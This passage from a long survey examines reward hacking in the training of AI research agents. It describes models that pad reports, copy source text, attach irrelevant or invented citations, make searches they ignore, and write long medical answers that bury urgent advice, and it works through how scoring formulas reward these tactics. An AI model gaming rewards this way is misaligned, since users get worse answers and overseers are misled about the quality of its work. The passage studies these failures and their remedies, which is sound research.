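| Three bad claims given proper sources | 10 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.82 |
| Six bad claims deleted | 4 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |

Adding ten filler sentences raises the reward as much as finding proper sources for three bad claims, which would take more searching and might fail. Padding raises the reward most for an agent that still cites badly, perhaps because it is early in its training. If nine of the ten original claims had good sources, the same ten sentences would raise the reward only from 0.94 to 0.97.

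Deleting the six bad claims raises the reward even more, and readers might welcome that because the remaining claims are all properly sourced. But the same rule would give full marks to a report containing only one safe claim with a good citation. In DR Tulu's training, the rubric score discourages such reports because leaving out content tends to lose rubric points. It discourages copied sentences or filler only if a criterion happens to penalize them.

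Filler would leave the reward at 0.64 if the program that extracts claims, the first step of the scoring, skipped empty remarks. The formula has a rule for claims that need no citation, so some are evidently expected to get through, but perhaps not the emptiest. Copied sentences raise the reward more reliably, since they contain real facts with real sources. The incentive to pad also depends on how much the citation reward counts in the total relative to the rubric score.

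### Several sources for one claim

When a claim cites several snippets, the formula joins their text and the judge scores the combined text. This is sensible when a claim draws on two sources and neither is enough alone, but it also means that an irrelevant source can go unnoticed when it is cited alongside a good one.

If the sentence about securities law from the first section cites one legal paper that confirms it and four sources that add nothing, the judge should still find full support, because the bundle contains the legal paper. f should still be 1, so the four extra citations don't change the reward in this case. If the judge marked each source separately, only one of the five might pass.

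Extra citations start to raise the expected reward when the agent doesn't know which of its snippets supports the claim. If each snippet independently has a 30% chance of supporting it, citing one gives a 30% chance of full marks. Citing five gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, provided the judge finds a supporting snippet among them. The reader also has to search the five snippets for that support.

The table of marks shows a similar incentive for claims that have no good source. A claim that needs a citation and has none gets f = 0. With a doubtful citation, it gets 0 at worst, and 0.67 if the judge finds partial support. So adding a citation to such a claim never lowers its score, as long as the ID is valid.

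### What the formula does catch

The clearest case is an invented ID, a known fault of language models that a program can detect here by looking up each ID in the list of retrieved snippets. If the six bad claims in the example had each cited a different invented ID, only four of the ten IDs would be valid, and the reward would be 0.40 instead of 0.64. The rule counts each ID once, so an agent that used the same invented ID for all six claims would score 0.56.

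The formula also penalizes claims that need a source but have none, and claims whose only citation is irrelevant. It doesn't reward the number of citations, so doubling the citations on fully supported claims leaves the reward unchanged. This is an improvement on a criterion such as "cites several sources".

But this formula ignores source quality. A snippet from a careless blog that states the claim in full earns the same mark as one from a careful study, and two news sites repeating the same press release count as much as two independent investigations. Even a judge that applied the formula perfectly could give full marks to a report with poor sources.

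### Signs of this in DR Tulu's reports

Shao and colleagues describe verbatim copying, the same tactic as adding copied sentences in the calculation. They present it as a behavior that new rubric criteria, written during training, can identify and suppress. They don't say how often it occurred, so the remark shows that the developers took the problem seriously, not that it was common.

One published report was on how a particular variant of the gene CACNA1A causes disease. The agent was instructed to put citation tags around the exact claim that a source supports. Instead, it often made a claim outside the tags and then added a separate sentence inside them that restated something about a source.

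At one point the report sensibly recommends measuring calcium currents in cultured cells, but it cites no source for this. The next sentence says that variant catalogs emphasize the need for functional studies, and it cites a page whose title describes a count of 90 variants reported for a related disease. Elsewhere, the report states six times, in slightly different words, that a form of migraine with poor coordination is associated with particular mutations in the gene, and it cites the same snippet each time.

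Whether these additions raised the reward depends on how the extraction step divides such passages into claims. The cited sentence is easy to support if it is extracted as a separate claim, but some of the gain is lost if the recommendation before it is also extracted and marked as needing a source. The model may also have learned the habit from the worked examples it imitated before reinforcement learning rather than from the citation reward, which was used for only about a third of the training steps. This is also a single report, which the developers chose as an example of the agent doing well.

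Copying also makes the gains in citation precision and recall on the benchmark of scientific questions harder to interpret, because even an independent judge would count a copied sentence as well cited. Some of those gains could come from choosing statements that are easier to support.

### Models that learned to copy

In two experiments from late 2026, models began copying during training. Both experiments used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model receives a question with retrieved passages and writes an answer from them. The models did not do the searching themselves, so the results apply to research agents by analogy, but the analogy is close where the reward depends on whether a source supports a sentence.

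Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained models on the share of sentences in an answer that the passages support, as judged by a smaller checking model. This is much like the recall part of DR Tulu's reward. They divide sentences into those mostly copied from the passages and those the model wrote itself, and show that the reward equals:

R = sₐ + ρ(s_c − sₐ)

Here sₐ is the share of the model's own sentences that are supported, s_c is the same share for copied sentences, and ρ is the proportion of sentences that are copied. Copied sentences are nearly always better supported, so R rises with ρ even if the model's own writing doesn't improve.

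The size of the effect depends on how much more often models' own sentences lack support than copied ones do. In one set of human-labelled answers, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves lacked support, against 1.9% of the copied ones. At those rates, increasing the share of copied sentences from 40% to 80% would raise the reward from about 0.92 to 0.96. Under GRPO, even a gain this small can be enough to reinforce copying if it is reliable.

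Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B and tested it on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that call for answers of a few sentences. During training, the model learned to raise its citation reward without providing better evidence. The researchers also tried two common defenses, a penalty for drifting from the original model (the KL penalty) and a penalty for copying. All figures except length are percentages.

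| Measure | No training | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO with copying penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 87.1 | 98.9 | 92.3 | 92.0 |
| Exact match | 45.5 | 27.6 | 41.8 | 20.2 |
| Words copied | 38.8 | 72.8 | 39.2 | 11.8 |
| Length in words | 73.5 | 13.7 | 60.0 | 36.9 |
| Empty sentences | 21.5 | 18.1 | 28.5 | 67.4 |
| Refusals | 6.1 | 0.0 | 14.7 | 64.5 |

Under plain GRPO, the reward came close to its maximum while exact match with the known answers fell by 18 points. The higher share of copied words is a little misleading because the answers also became much shorter. Multiplying the averages suggests that copied words per answer fell from roughly 29 to 10, while the model's own words fell from about 45 to 4.

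The two defenses mostly changed how the model gained reward. When copying was penalized, the model turned to empty sentences and declined to answer almost two thirds of the questions. An empty sentence is one that the checker accepts based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. Such sentences are similar to the filler sentences in the calculation. Pham and colleagues found that a reward that gives no credit for copied or empty sentences, and compares sentences instead of whole answers, prevented all of these shortcuts.

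Part of the difficulty is that GRPO compares whole answers and gives every word in an answer the same advantage. In samples from models before training, among the sentences it affected, GRPO would have reinforced 72.0% of those that were copied, 75.5% of those the model had written itself with real support, and even 58.8% of the empty ones. A padded sentence in a high-scoring DR Tulu report would be reinforced in the same way.

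A reward that was even easier to compute led to more extreme copying. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained RAG models with GRPO and a related method, GDPO, using measures of word overlap as the reward. These measures stood in for the criteria of "reference-free" judges, which grade an answer against the retrieved text without access to the correct answer. The trained models learned to paste in the retrieved text.

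To see how copying source text affected the answers, Nagori used PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers, and counted only answers that the model stated itself. Models trained with the project's own training program averaged 0.21 accuracy, down from 0.51 before training. Across twelve retrained models, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74). A reference-free judge would still have rated the copied text as highly faithful to its source.

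Accuracy fell to 0.21 because the copied text took the place of an answer, not because the models had come to believe wrong answers. When a model answered first and pasted the text afterwards, its answer was unaffected and the copied text only added clutter. A research agent would probably answer first too, because its rubric score still rewards answering the question. The copying appeared in three model families. It also occurred every time with papers published after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have been reciting memorized text.

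Nagori also tested a common remedy by switching cleaning and a penalty for badly formatted output on and off independently. All four combinations used the same six random seeds, which fix the element of chance in training, so the comparison was fair. With cleaning alone, the copy rate was 0.27. With the format penalty, it was 0.99. The penalty levels off, so it may have stopped making a difference. If every answer in a group has the same penalty, it cancels out, as a shared bonus does, and the ranking then depends on the overlap measures. The copy rates alone can't confirm this explanation, but they show that a rule against one kind of gaming can make another kind worse.

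### Searching without using the results

An agent can also make tool calls without relying on the results. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking in *Proof-of-Use*. They define it as earning high rewards for well-formed tool calls and correct final answers while the reasoning does not causally depend on what the tools return. DR Tulu's search reward allows this, because an agent earns the full reward by making three queries, whether or not it uses the results.

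Ma and colleagues studied agents that answer short factual questions with known answers. Their main comparison was DeepResearcher, a method that rewards only correct format and correct answers. When they retrained it with a larger set of search tools, its calls became concentrated on fewer of them during training. By the end, 94.6% of calls were web searches and 3.2% opened a page. It was less accurate than with the smaller set of tools on five of the seven test sets.

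That pattern is suspicious but doesn't prove that the agent ignored its results. Search snippets often contain the answer to a short factual question, so the agent may not need to open the page. In a second, more direct test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of some search results with the single word "content" and left the surrounding structure intact. The agent wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next check. They print one such case and describe the behavior as consistent across questions, but they don't report how often it occurred.

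If the model already knows the answer or can guess it, searching adds nothing to its reward beyond the credit for a correctly formatted call. *SOAR* (Kuang, 2026) describes a related failure in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning bypass the retrieved information, rely on their own unreliable knowledge and fabricate a wrong answer. Kuang had the agent keep retrieved information separate from its own knowledge and added a reward for consistency with the stated source. Together, these changes reduced such fabrication by 74.8%.

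The remedy in *Proof-of-Use* starts with a citation reward much like the valid-ID check in DR Tulu. After each search, the agent must state whether the results helped and, if so, which ones. It gets +1 if the statement is well formed and the IDs exist, and −1 otherwise. An agent could earn the +1 by always answering yes and naming any real ID, so Ma and colleagues added a test of whether the evidence matters.

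The test replaces the text of the cited results with unrelated text and measures the probability the model now gives to the answer "yes, this helped". If the probability was 0.9 with the real results and drops to 0.2 with the unrelated text, the reward is 0.7. If it only drops to 0.88, the reward is 0.02, because the answer hardly depended on the results. When the agent has answered no, the test instead inserts a passage that looks relevant and rewards the agent for a rise in the probability of "yes".

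With these rewards, the agent answered 67.2% of questions correctly on the HotpotQA test set, as graded by a language model, compared with 61.7% for the retrained DeepResearcher. It also handled a deliberately useless extra tool better. On one set of biomedical questions, adding the tool lowered its score by 1.7 points, compared with 7.1 for DeepResearcher. When the agent received the word "content" instead of results, it marked the output as unhelpful and tried another tool.

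However, accuracy can improve without better use of evidence, and Ma and colleagues don't report how often either agent ignored its results over a full test set. The main version of their test also examines only the agent's verdict on the results, at one step per rollout. An agent could learn to give sensitive verdicts and still take its final answer from memory.

*Proof-of-Use* also uses a reward based on Faithfulness, a score from the evaluation toolkit RAGAS, to connect the final answer to the evidence. Nagori tested this score, among others, on models that had learned to copy. It returned no result for 28% to 41% of their answers, compared with 4% to 7% for the same questions before training, so an average would leave out many of the answers that most needed checking. *Proof-of-Use* gradually shifts the weight from this score to the correctness of the answer during training, which should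 limit the damage, but a research agent writing a long report has no answer key to make that shift possible.

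## Whether training teaches models to cite for show

Many graders give credit for citations without opening the sources, so an invented reference can score as well as a real one. A model trained on those scores could learn to cite for show. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether this explains why language models invent references. The more common explanation is that a model doesn't know the right source and makes up a plausible one.

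Naboulsi pre-registered the study, filing his predictions and planned analyses before any model answered a question. The models answered from memory, without searching the web, so the results are only indirect evidence about research agents.

### Fabrication at each stage of training

The study used 900 questions, split equally among US federal court cases, scientific papers and medicine. In each field, 100 questions had well-known sources that a capable model should be able to name. Another 100 had obscure sources, cited by fewer than 50 other works, that a model has probably not memorized. The last 100 were unanswerable because they were about something that doesn't exist, so any source a model offered as the answer had to be fabricated.

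Naboulsi predicted that training would increase fabrication most on obscure questions, where a real source exists and the incentive to invent a source is strongest. If models fabricated only because they couldn't name a correct source, they should behave about the same on obscure and unanswerable questions, since they can seldom name one for either.

He tested three open models, each at four stages. The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then teaches it to imitate worked examples, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely. The fourth stage is the final release, which for the two Tülu 3 models also included a round of reinforcement learning. Post-training covers every stage after the base model.

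The twelve versions, or checkpoints, answered every question under four prompts, producing 43,200 answers. A program looked up each citation in databases of papers and court cases, and a language model with web search rechecked the doubtful ones. The table shows the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation, across all questions and prompts.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final release |
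|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 9.4% | 35.6% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 9.0% | 28.5% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 3.3% | 34.1% | 49.4% | 48.9% |

On the obscure questions alone, Naboulsi used a statistical model to estimate a rise from 4.8% to 56.7%. He later added three more checkpoints, and the estimate for all fifteen was a rise from 8.1% to 44.8%.

Much of this rise comes from citing more often, since only an answer with a citation can contain a fabricated one. The OLMo 2 base model included a citation in only 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the final release. In Naboulsi's counts, among answers with citations that could be checked, the share with a fabricated citation rose from about 44% to 66% in the smaller Tülu model, but it hardly changed in the larger one (just under 50%) or in OLMo 2 (about 64%). These last two models fabricated more mostly because training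 taught them to cite more.

The largest jump came with SFT, which trains the model to imitate examples and uses no reward, although a grader's preferences may have influenced which examples the developers chose. DPO added another 12 to 16 points, and a preference for answers that look well sourced could have had a direct effect at this stage. The last stage changed the rate by less than two points. DR Tulu's citing habits could also have formed mostly before its last stage of training.

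### The prediction that failed

Fabrication did not rise significantly faster on obscure questions than on known ones. Each stage of training multiplied the odds of fabrication by about 2.4 for known questions, and by a further 1.09 for obscure ones (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21).

This first result was weak evidence either way. Naboulsi had planned 23 checkpoints but ran only twelve, which gave the test a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the registered size. With fifteen checkpoints, the chance was 83%, and the extra factor came out at 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction. He reports this as evidence against the prediction, but notes that the study still had too little power at the stricter threshold he had set to account for multiple tests.

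The failure is evidence against the idea that models learned to fabricate citations selectively, when a question is hard but a source exists. It is weaker evidence against cruder reward hacking. A grader that never opens sources gives a fake citation the same credit on any question, so training on its scores could raise fabrication on all questions. But a broad rise could also have causes unrelated to reward.

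### Asking for sources

The clearest result comes from changing the prompt while keeping the model the same. One prompt contained only the question, and another also asked for at least two academic citations. The table gives estimated fabrication rates.

| Checkpoints | Bare question | Asked for citations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original twelve: base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Original twelve: post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
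| All fifteen: base | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| All fifteen: post-trained | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

The change in fabrication rate among post-trained models exceeds the change among base models by 47.8 points in the original set and by 41.5 in the larger one. The original base models' rate fell because they mostly stopped citing when asked for citations, so the fall does not show that they were avoiding fabrication. The rate for Qwen2.5-72B, the base model that Naboulsi added later, rose from 47.8% to 71.7%. Only the rise among post-trained models held up in both sets.

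Longer answers have room for more citations, so a third prompt asked for at least three detailed paragraphs without mentioning sources. Post-trained models fabricated 28.4 points less often with this prompt than with the request for citations, so length alone doesn't explain the effect.

The number of citations explains part of the difference between base and post-trained models. An answer counts as fabricated if even one of its citations is fake. If each citation had a 40% chance of being fake, an answer with one citation would count as fabricated 40% of the time and an answer with two 64% of the time, even though each citation was no more likely to be fake. When Naboulsi adjusted for citation count in the larger set, the odds ratio for that difference fell from 6.75 to 2.28. He cautions that the adjustment doesn't cleanly separate the two effects, because the prompt also changes the count.

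A more serious problem is that post-trained models are better at following instructions. A model that can't search can only comply with a request for two citations by writing them from memory, and it would do so even if no grader had ever rewarded a citation. Results from the fourth prompt fit this explanation. That prompt told models that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, and fabrication on unanswerable questions fell from 55.0% to 13.9% across the original checkpoints. The models seem to have followed whichever instruction they got. Naboulsi answers the question in his title with "possibly, but not proven", and acknowledges that the design can't separate instruction-following from a learned preference for citations.

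### A grader that only counts

Naboulsi also asked whether a careless grader would favor the models that fabricate more. He built a simple preference model that used four surface features of an answer: the number of citations, their formatting, and how plausible the author names and publication venues looked. It had no information about whether the sources existed. He trained it on Tülu 3 answers, then used it to compare 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 answers, each with one answer from the base model and one from the final release. It ranked the final release's answer higher 86% of the time.

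Nearly all of that preference came from the number of citations. In pairs with equal numbers of citations, the figure dropped to 51.6%, and 856 of those 904 pairs were ties. Plausible names and tidy formatting added almost nothing. Naboulsi added this comparison after seeing that his registered control was too loose, because it still allowed an answer with no citations to be paired with an answer that had one.

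The 86% is less surprising given that the OLMo 2 base model averaged 0.09 citations per answer and the final release 1.31. Any grader that favors citations would choose the final release. Half of the Tülu 3 answers used for training came from post-trained models. If the preference model learned to tell these from the base models' answers, it may have learned little more than the difference in how often they cite. The experiment shows what a citation-counting reward would favor, but not that the developers of Tülu 3 or OLMo 2 used one.

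### Signs of fabrication inside the model

In the remaining experiment, Naboulsi looked for signs of fabrication using probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations as it processes text. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random fabricated citation as more likely to be fabricated than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance.

He first trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones. It scored 0.95 on that task but 0.43 on citations, no better than probes trained on shuffled labels. A second probe, trained directly on citations, scored 0.89 on citations from questions it had not seen. A probe for the difficulty of the question scored only 0.52 on the same citations, so the second probe was probably not just detecting hard questions.

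The activations therefore differ between fabricated and real citations. The probe could be detecting how familiar a title or name is, so this difference does not show that the model represents a citation as fake. Naboulsi had registered this test for a 70-billion-parameter model but only had the resources to run it on a compressed copy of the smaller Tülu model. The result might help with detecting fabrication, but it does not show whether a reward caused the fabrication.

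### One annotator and an unsteady judge

All the fabrication rates depend on the automated checks. Only Naboulsi compared these with human judgment, by labelling 150 citations without seeing the automated verdicts. After weighting to match the full set, the verdicts matched his labels 71.9% of the time. There was no second annotator, so we can't tell how often another person would have disagreed with his labels.

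However, he labeled as fabricated 8 of 20 citations that the databases had confirmed as real. He therefore had the language model re-examine 6,852 such citations, and the main results include the resulting corrections. Without them, the main difference falls from 47.8 points to 33.5, and the gap between asking for citations and asking for length falls from 28.4 points to 12.6.

The language model's verdicts also drifted during the run. It labeled 36.9% of citations as fabricated early on and about 49% later, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. Naboulsi found no sign that this drift affected some training stages more than others. One of two tests did show a difference between prompts, mainly for the prompt that encouraged admitting uncertainty. The individual rates are therefore rough estimates, and the large differences between groups are more reliable.

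### What human raters prefer

Human votes can also introduce a preference for citations into training, because developers use them to build rewards. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on models that search the web. Users asked a question, read answers from two anonymous models and chose the answer they preferred.

Miroyan and colleagues then estimated how differences between the two answers affected the odds of winning. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, one with a one-unit lead in citations on their normalized scale would win about 55% of the time. The coefficient for length was larger, at 0.334.

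A language model also compared each claim with the page it cited in about 800 conversations. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. This suggests that users gave credit for citations without checking them, in which case citation stuffing would increase any reward modeled on their votes.

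Miroyan and colleagues stress that the evidence is only correlational. Answers with more citations may also have covered more ground, and users may have voted for the broader coverage. For some of the citations labeled "irrelevant", the claim went only slightly beyond what the page said. *OmniScientist* (2025) found a similar pattern in votes on literature reviews, where answers with more citations consistently scored higher and those that discussed a few important works in depth often lost. That finding has similar limits.

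A better-controlled analysis suggests the opposite. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) examines 12,249 comparisons from *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers vote on answers to questions about scientific literature. Both answers in each pair drew on the same retrieved papers, and the analysis adjusted for length and unique content. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in source diversity raised it by 1.8 points. Comparisons by annotators with PhDs showed the same pattern, though there were only 169 of them.

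The two analyses don't necessarily conflict. Answers with more citations may win more raw votes because they are also longer and fuller. When length and fullness are held fixed, raters may see the extra citations as clutter. The raters also differed, as one group were researchers and the other was anyone who visited a public website. *Search Arena* alone doesn't show that people always prefer more citations.

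How an agent might exploit such preferences also depends on the diversity of its sources. An agent that cites one snippet six times raises its citation count and lowers its diversity, and the researchers would tend to mark it down for both. Adding four new but useless sources to a sentence raises both the count and the diversity, so the effects on the researchers' rating partly cancel.

Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs to four language models that could not open the sources. All four preferred diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did, by 5.2 to 7.5 points per standard deviation. They differed on the number of citations. One, trained specifically as a reward model, penalized extra citations by 12.8 points, while two showed no significant preference. Whether a language-model judge encourages citation stuffing may therefore depend on the model.

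### From careful raters to a reward

Developers can warn raters about this bias. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had 16 experts compare pairs of research reports. The guidelines told the experts that more citations are not automatically better, asked them to check that citations were relevant and supported the claims, and gave a similar warning about length. The experts were expected to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, and any comparison that took less than three minutes was sent back for another review.

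At least three experts judged each of the 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time on average. This agreement doesn't show whether the warning worked, because experts who shared a bias would also agree with each other.

Lv and colleagues used these choices to train a model that writes rubrics. The model earned a reward when its rubric scored the experts' preferred report higher. On new pairs, the best version did this 65.7% of the time. The rubrics then served as the reward for training research agents, so if the experts favored citations, the agents could learn the same preference.

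Training may not teach the agent the experts' care over sources, because the judge receives the question, one criterion and the report, but not the pages that the report cites. If a criterion asks for well-supported claims, the judge can only assess whether they look well supported. The rubrics raised one agent's score on DeepResearch Bench, a test of long reports, from 41.8 to 49.3, compared with 43.4 for rubrics written by GPT-5. But that score measures comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability, none of which requires checking the sources.

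### An experiment that could isolate the reward

Naboulsi's models had to cite from memory, whereas a research agent can cite pages it has found. A program can also catch an invented snippet ID, so an agent that cites for show is more likely to cite a real page that doesn't support its claim. Naboulsi planned to count such cases separately, but the instructions to his judge covered only whether a source existed, and the judge never used the category. Search doesn't eliminate false answers either. Naboulsi cites work by Magesh and colleagues in which commercial legal research tools with access to case databases still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

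Naboulsi points out that testing whether a reward causes the behavior requires changing the reward during training. One could train three copies of the same research agent with the same questions, search tools and rubric. The first would earn a bonus for including citations regardless of their content, the second only for citations that support their claims, and the third would get no bonus. Each version would need several training runs so that chance differences between runs aren't mistaken for an effect of the reward.

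The tests should include prompts that don't mention citations, since a model asked for sources might cite them only because it was told to. Some questions should also have no supporting page in the searchable collection, like Naboulsi's unanswerable questions. Graders not involved in the training would then check each claim against the page it cites.

If only the first copy began to attach useless sources, the unchecked bonus would be the likely cause, because all three copies started with the same habits and the same ability to follow instructions. If all three did so equally, the habit more likely came from the shared rubric or earlier training. Wang, Hao and colleagues used the same basic design in their self-praise experiment.

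## How longer answers collect more rubric points

The experiment outlined above would also work for length, but part of the incentive to write longer answers follows from how the basic rubric score is calculated. Each extra paragraph is another chance to meet a criterion, and a paragraph that meets none usually loses no points.

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight and a report meets four of them, for a score of 0.40. The agent then adds six paragraphs, each aimed at a different unmet criterion with a 0.3 chance of meeting it. On average, they meet 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 more criteria, so the expected score rises to 0.58.

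A penalty for irrelevant material may not be enough to prevent this. If the padded report always loses one point, the value of one criterion, its expected total is 4 + 1.8 − 1 = 4.8 points, or 0.48. It scores below the original only if all six added paragraphs fail, which happens about 12% of the time. The penalty would have to exceed 1.8 points for padding to lower the average score. If the penalty is fixed, adding a seventh paragraph does not increase it.

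The agent can also attempt each unmet criterion more than once. With three independent attempts, the chance of meeting it rises from 30% to about 66%, and the expected score, before any penalty, rises to 0.79. Under GRPO, padding only has to work often enough to raise the average score of padded reports.

This can happen even if the judge makes no mistakes, because the extra paragraphs may meet criteria that matter little to the reader. Adding up the points also lets a report make up for a serious omission. If a report misses the criterion for answering the question, it loses 0.1, but it can regain that 0.1 with a paragraph that meets any other unmet criterion.

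### A medical model that scored higher and answered worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, separately for medicine, science, dialogue and writing. The reward was the usual weighted sum, and the models answered without searching the web.

In medicine, the researchers tested the models on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The first set is specific to each question and resembles the training rubrics, and they call the score on it coverage. The second set, which physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training, checks whether an answer gets the main decision right for the user. They call that score appropriateness.

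Averaged over three training runs, the smaller model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. Most of the drop in appropriateness came early in training. When the researchers repeated the runs and saved more checkpoints, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

One test message was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that a referral to emergency care should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

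The measured loss depends on the judge. It was 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the scores above, but only 8 with a judge from the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's grades matched physicians' grades nearly as well as physicians' grades matched each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement), though it did worse on complex responses.

The researchers found the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recalculating the reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, which is within the roughly one-point change from rewording an answer. An answer could therefore drop its main advice, name one more relevant item and still score higher.

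Adding correct, relevant material that no criterion asked for raised the reward by 22.7 points in medicine and by 10.8 to 18.9 in the other domains. A strict judge would have given this material no points unless it happened to meet a criterion, so some of this gain was probably judge error.

Two language models also compared the trained and untrained models' answers without seeing a rubric or knowing which model wrote which answer. Their instructions covered usefulness, relevance, fit to the user and unnecessary length. The table shows the share of decided comparisons that the untrained model won. The last column shows the change after training on four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition.

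| Domain | Untrained model preferred by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained model preferred by GPT-5.6-luna | Change on general criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 |

Training made the answers worse in medicine but better in writing. The researchers have no firm explanation for the improvement. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model, though GPT-5.6-luna did so only narrowly.

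The judges disagreed almost completely on science, which is probably the closest of the four domains to a research agent's work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answers even though at most 1% of them passed its own check for repetition and unhelpful material. It evidently gave more weight to the extra completeness than to the length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not.

### Criteria that count only as a group

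The paper's remedy, ProRubric, keeps the content of the criteria but changes the scoring. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups, which the researchers call protocol-level dimensions because they follow the stages of a clinical protocol. The model then rewrites each group as a short description ending in a failure clause. The judge gives one verdict per group, and the answer earns the group's full weight only if it meets every requirement in the group and the failure clause doesn't apply.

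One training question came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its original rubric had 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. ProRubric turned them into four weighted groups: recognizing an emergency (59), possible causes (118), the examinations to expect (36) and clear communication (20). An answer fails the first group if it presents the situation as non-urgent, no matter how many causes and examinations it lists.

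The same change would remove most of the incentive in the ten-criterion example. Suppose the four criteria that the report already meets form one group and the other six form two groups of three. The report still scores 0.40, but the six extra paragraphs now complete a group only if all three of its paragraphs succeed, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%. The expected gain drops from 0.18 to about 0.016, so even the one-point penalty would make padding lower the expected score.

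ProRubric raised the smaller medical model's appropriateness score to 36.8, compared with 26.0 for the additive rubric, and its coverage score to 35.0. The larger model's appropriateness score was 45.8, compared with 29.5. The smaller model answered the fever message in 5,277 characters and met both criteria.

The remedy is only partial. The smaller model's appropriateness remained well below the untrained model's 54.1, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, more than three times the original length. The score is still the sum of the groups' points, so an agent can gain by attempting another group.

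ProRubric also did slightly worse on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions that rewards broad coverage. With the smaller model, it scored 61.1 against 62.9 for the additive rubric, and with the larger model, 64.9 against 65.8. The researchers attribute this to its tendency to summarize the main approaches and leave out niche cases. Those omissions could matter for a research agent asked to survey a field.

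### Is the problem the length or the sum?

The researchers tried several other changes to the medical training to find out why appropriateness fell. These are the results for the smaller model, averaged over three runs for every trained version:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive rubric | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
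| Additive rubric, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly improved appropriateness, whereas grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss. The researchers conclude that length is "the vehicle, not the cause". That may go too far. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the model had to be concise.

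The table also shows that the sum can't be the only reason answers grow. The model trained on a single overall rating, which has no separate points to collect, still wrote 10,700 characters on average. A list of desirable content may encourage long answers no matter how the judge turns it into a score.

Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed a similar decline on rubrics that mostly reward including things and leave out important faults, and a further result supports them. When the researchers added one criterion to the additive rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2. This gain was nearly as large as the one from grouping, although the new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check. Adding it to ProRubric as well raised appropriateness to 43.1, so grouping and the new criterion seem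 to fix partly different problems.

### Other reasons that answers grow

Some judges give text higher scores because it is long. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) examined the link between length and reward in training on human preferences, before rubric rewards became common. Developers have since tried to remove this bias, with mixed results.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They measured how often each model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one, first when the correct answer was about 171 words long and then when it was padded to about 477. An older model favored the padded answers, but several newer ones penalized them, sometimes so heavily that they preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

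Those models rate a whole answer without a rubric. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) suggests that a rubric makes judges less sensitive to length itself. Among answers to the same question, all six judges tested tended to score longer ones higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But two models had almost the same average scores, 0.875 and 0.868, even though one wrote 2.3 times as much as the other. This is probably because an answer that covers more criteria is both longer and better, while a wordier style doesn't raise the score. The answers were only a few hundred characters long, and the models that wrote them hadn't been trained to exploit the rubric.

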